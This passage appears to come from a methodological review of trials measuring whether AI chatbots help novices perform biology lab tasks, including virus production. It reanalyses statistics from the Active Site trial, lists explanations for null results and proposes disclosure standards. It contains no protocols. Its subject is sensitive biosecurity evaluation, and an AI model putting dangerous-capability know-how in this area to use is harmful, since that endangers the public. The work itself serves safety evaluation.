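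Tokens per session are also a poor measure of help with growing cells, because they cover all five tasks. Someone who succeeded with cells early and then spent weeks asking a chatbot about DNA fragments would count as a heavy user. The number of uploaded images did not predict success either (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52), but that count omits images sent to Claude.

AI could provide a large benefit even if success truly did not vary with use, because the first few answers might supply most of what people needed. The Active Site finding is therefore weak evidence against a dose-response relationship. A better analysis would count only the prompts a person sent about cells before their first attempt, so that failures could not raise the count. A better design would randomly select half of the AI arm and tell them to consult a chatbot before every step.

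### The attendance-based result

The cell-growing task also gave different results depending on whom Hong and colleagues included.

| Participants | AI arm | Control arm | Difference in points | 95% interval | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 | 0.059 |
| Met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 | 1.5 to 31.8 | 0.025 |

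The AI arm has 11 more successes than the control arm in both rows, although the second row looks like stronger evidence that AI helped. The rule removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, and only 2 in each group had succeeded. Because the arms are now smaller, the same difference of 11 is a larger share of each. The ratio between the arms' success rates barely changed, from 1.25 to 1.28.

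The exclusions probably did not favour one arm much, since similar numbers of participants left each arm and those who left had succeeded at similar rates. But their reasons for leaving may have differed between arms. If controls left because they were frustrated and people with AI left for summer jobs, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Exit interviews could help show whether this happened.

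The P values are also weaker evidence than they appear. They come from one-sided tests, which do not test whether AI made people perform worse, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. Growing cells was one of several secondary outcomes, and the team did not adjust for multiple tests. Kelly and colleagues propose a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, and neither result is close to it.

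The analysis of time to success, which did not exclude people for poor attendance, gives better evidence that AI helped with this task. The AI arm succeeded about six days sooner, with an interval of one to 11 days. AI probably helped people grow cells, but the attendance-based result adds little evidence of this.

### Four explanations of a null result

A team should check whether the trial could have detected a benefit from AI before explaining why AI did not help. In the Active Site trial, the success rate on the three core tasks with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

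If the lack of benefit is real, it has at least four possible explanations, with different implications for security.

| Explanation | What the records would show | A more skilled attacker | A newer model | Design to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants did not use AI | Few or no prompts about the task | Would probably use it, and might benefit | Little change, unless it is easier to use | Randomly require some people to consult AI |
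| Participants used AI badly | The model could give the right answer, but people did not ask for it or rejected it | Could gain much more | May need less skill from the user | Randomise training in AI use |
| AI gave wrong help | People followed advice that experts judge to be wrong | Might notice the errors | May make fewer errors | Randomise people to the old or new model |
| AI could not address the bottleneck | People followed correct advice and still failed at the same step | May already have the missing skill or equipment | Little change, unless it can do the step itself | Randomise help with that step, with and without AI |

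To separate these explanations, coders can check whether each participant who failed consulted the AI on their last unfinished step, whether its answer was right, and whether they followed it. They should then compare the results with failures at the same step in the control arm. Kelly and colleagues recommend listing such failure modes before the trial, with criteria for detecting each one, because otherwise nobody can interpret a null result. Teams should also look for another of their examples, that AI makes people put in less effort.

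The Active Site records largely rule out non-use as an explanation. To judge the others, it helps to compare the results with the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

| Task | Planned rate, control arm | Planned rate, AI arm | Actual rate, control arm | Actual rate, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
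| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

The team expected AI to help most with cloning and least with growing cells, but the opposite happened. This fits poorly with the common view that text-based advice cannot help with hands-on skills. The models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for cloning, and these errors are a better explanation of why AI did not make it easier. The controls, who did not have AI, also fell 40 points short of the plan, so cloning was evidently much harder for everyone than the team expected.

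That makes the cloning result a poor guide to newer models. Hong and colleagues point out that biology-specific systems released since the trial make fewer errors of this kind. A team could get an early indication of how a current model would do by sending it the saved cloning prompts and asking experts to mark the old and new answers blind. This would not show how participants would respond to better answers, so a full test would still need a trial.

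In the Scale and SecureBio study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which is the best evidence that people use AI badly. On the short-answer benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues tested the models with a single prompt per question, so some participants might have done better by pasting in the question and submitting the reply. The chat logs could show whether participants never received the right answer or received it and rejected it. Inexperience may not fully explain the gap, because some participants had already worked on prompting or testing language models.

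Training could still make a difference. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Another expert complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few more years of practice. A trial of ordinary novices can measure only how well they do today, while a government deciding whether to allow a model's release may care more about how well they would do with practice.

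Everyone in the Active Site trial took the same course on using AI, so the trial cannot show what training adds. A new trial could randomly assign half of the AI arm to a longer course on using chatbots and the other half to an equally long course on an unrelated topic. If the trained group did better, poor use of the AI was part of the problem. If it did not, the course may have been bad, so the team should also check whether trained participants asked better questions. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether training changes the gap between the AI and no-AI arms needs about four times the sample of a simple comparison, so recruitment would take much longer.

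A bottleneck that AI cannot address is the most reassuring explanation, but only for the route tested. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that a lack of uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others. Attackers can also hire someone with the missing skill. A new system may also take over a step that earlier models could only describe, as the agents tested by Sperisen and colleagues did with the attacks from the RAND cyber trial.

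### What a trial report should disclose

The framework by Kelly and colleagues already covers much of what readers need to interpret an uplift estimate. Adapted to process evidence, it implies that a report should include:

- the registered plan, with every later change and the reason for it
- the intention-to-treat estimate as the main result, with effect sizes and intervals
- how the team defined and measured AI use, and the results in both arms
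- every exclusion and withdrawal by arm, with reasons, and the results with and without the excluded people
- measures of effort in both arms, such as active time and number of attempts
- the models and versions available on each date
- who knew participants' arms during coding and scoring, and how well coders agreed
- the ways the team expected AI might fail to help, and how it planned to detect each one
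- all sensitivity analyses, with the unplanned ones marked
- funding or free access from companies whose models the trial tested

Their call to publish data and prompts needs an exception for hazardous transcripts, which a few vetted reviewers can check instead. Process evidence also requires some disclosures that the framework does not spell out:

- the share of each arm at each level of use, reported over time as well as in total
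- the complier effect with use defined as any relevant prompt, alongside any stricter definition
- the share of records missing from each source, by arm
- the codebook, the number of people and units behind each percentage, and estimated coding errors by arm
- refusals, and how often participants eventually got the information they had asked for
- successes by shortcuts or unforeseen routes, with the original and rescored results
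- for a null result, how many failures fit each explanation, including those the team could not classify
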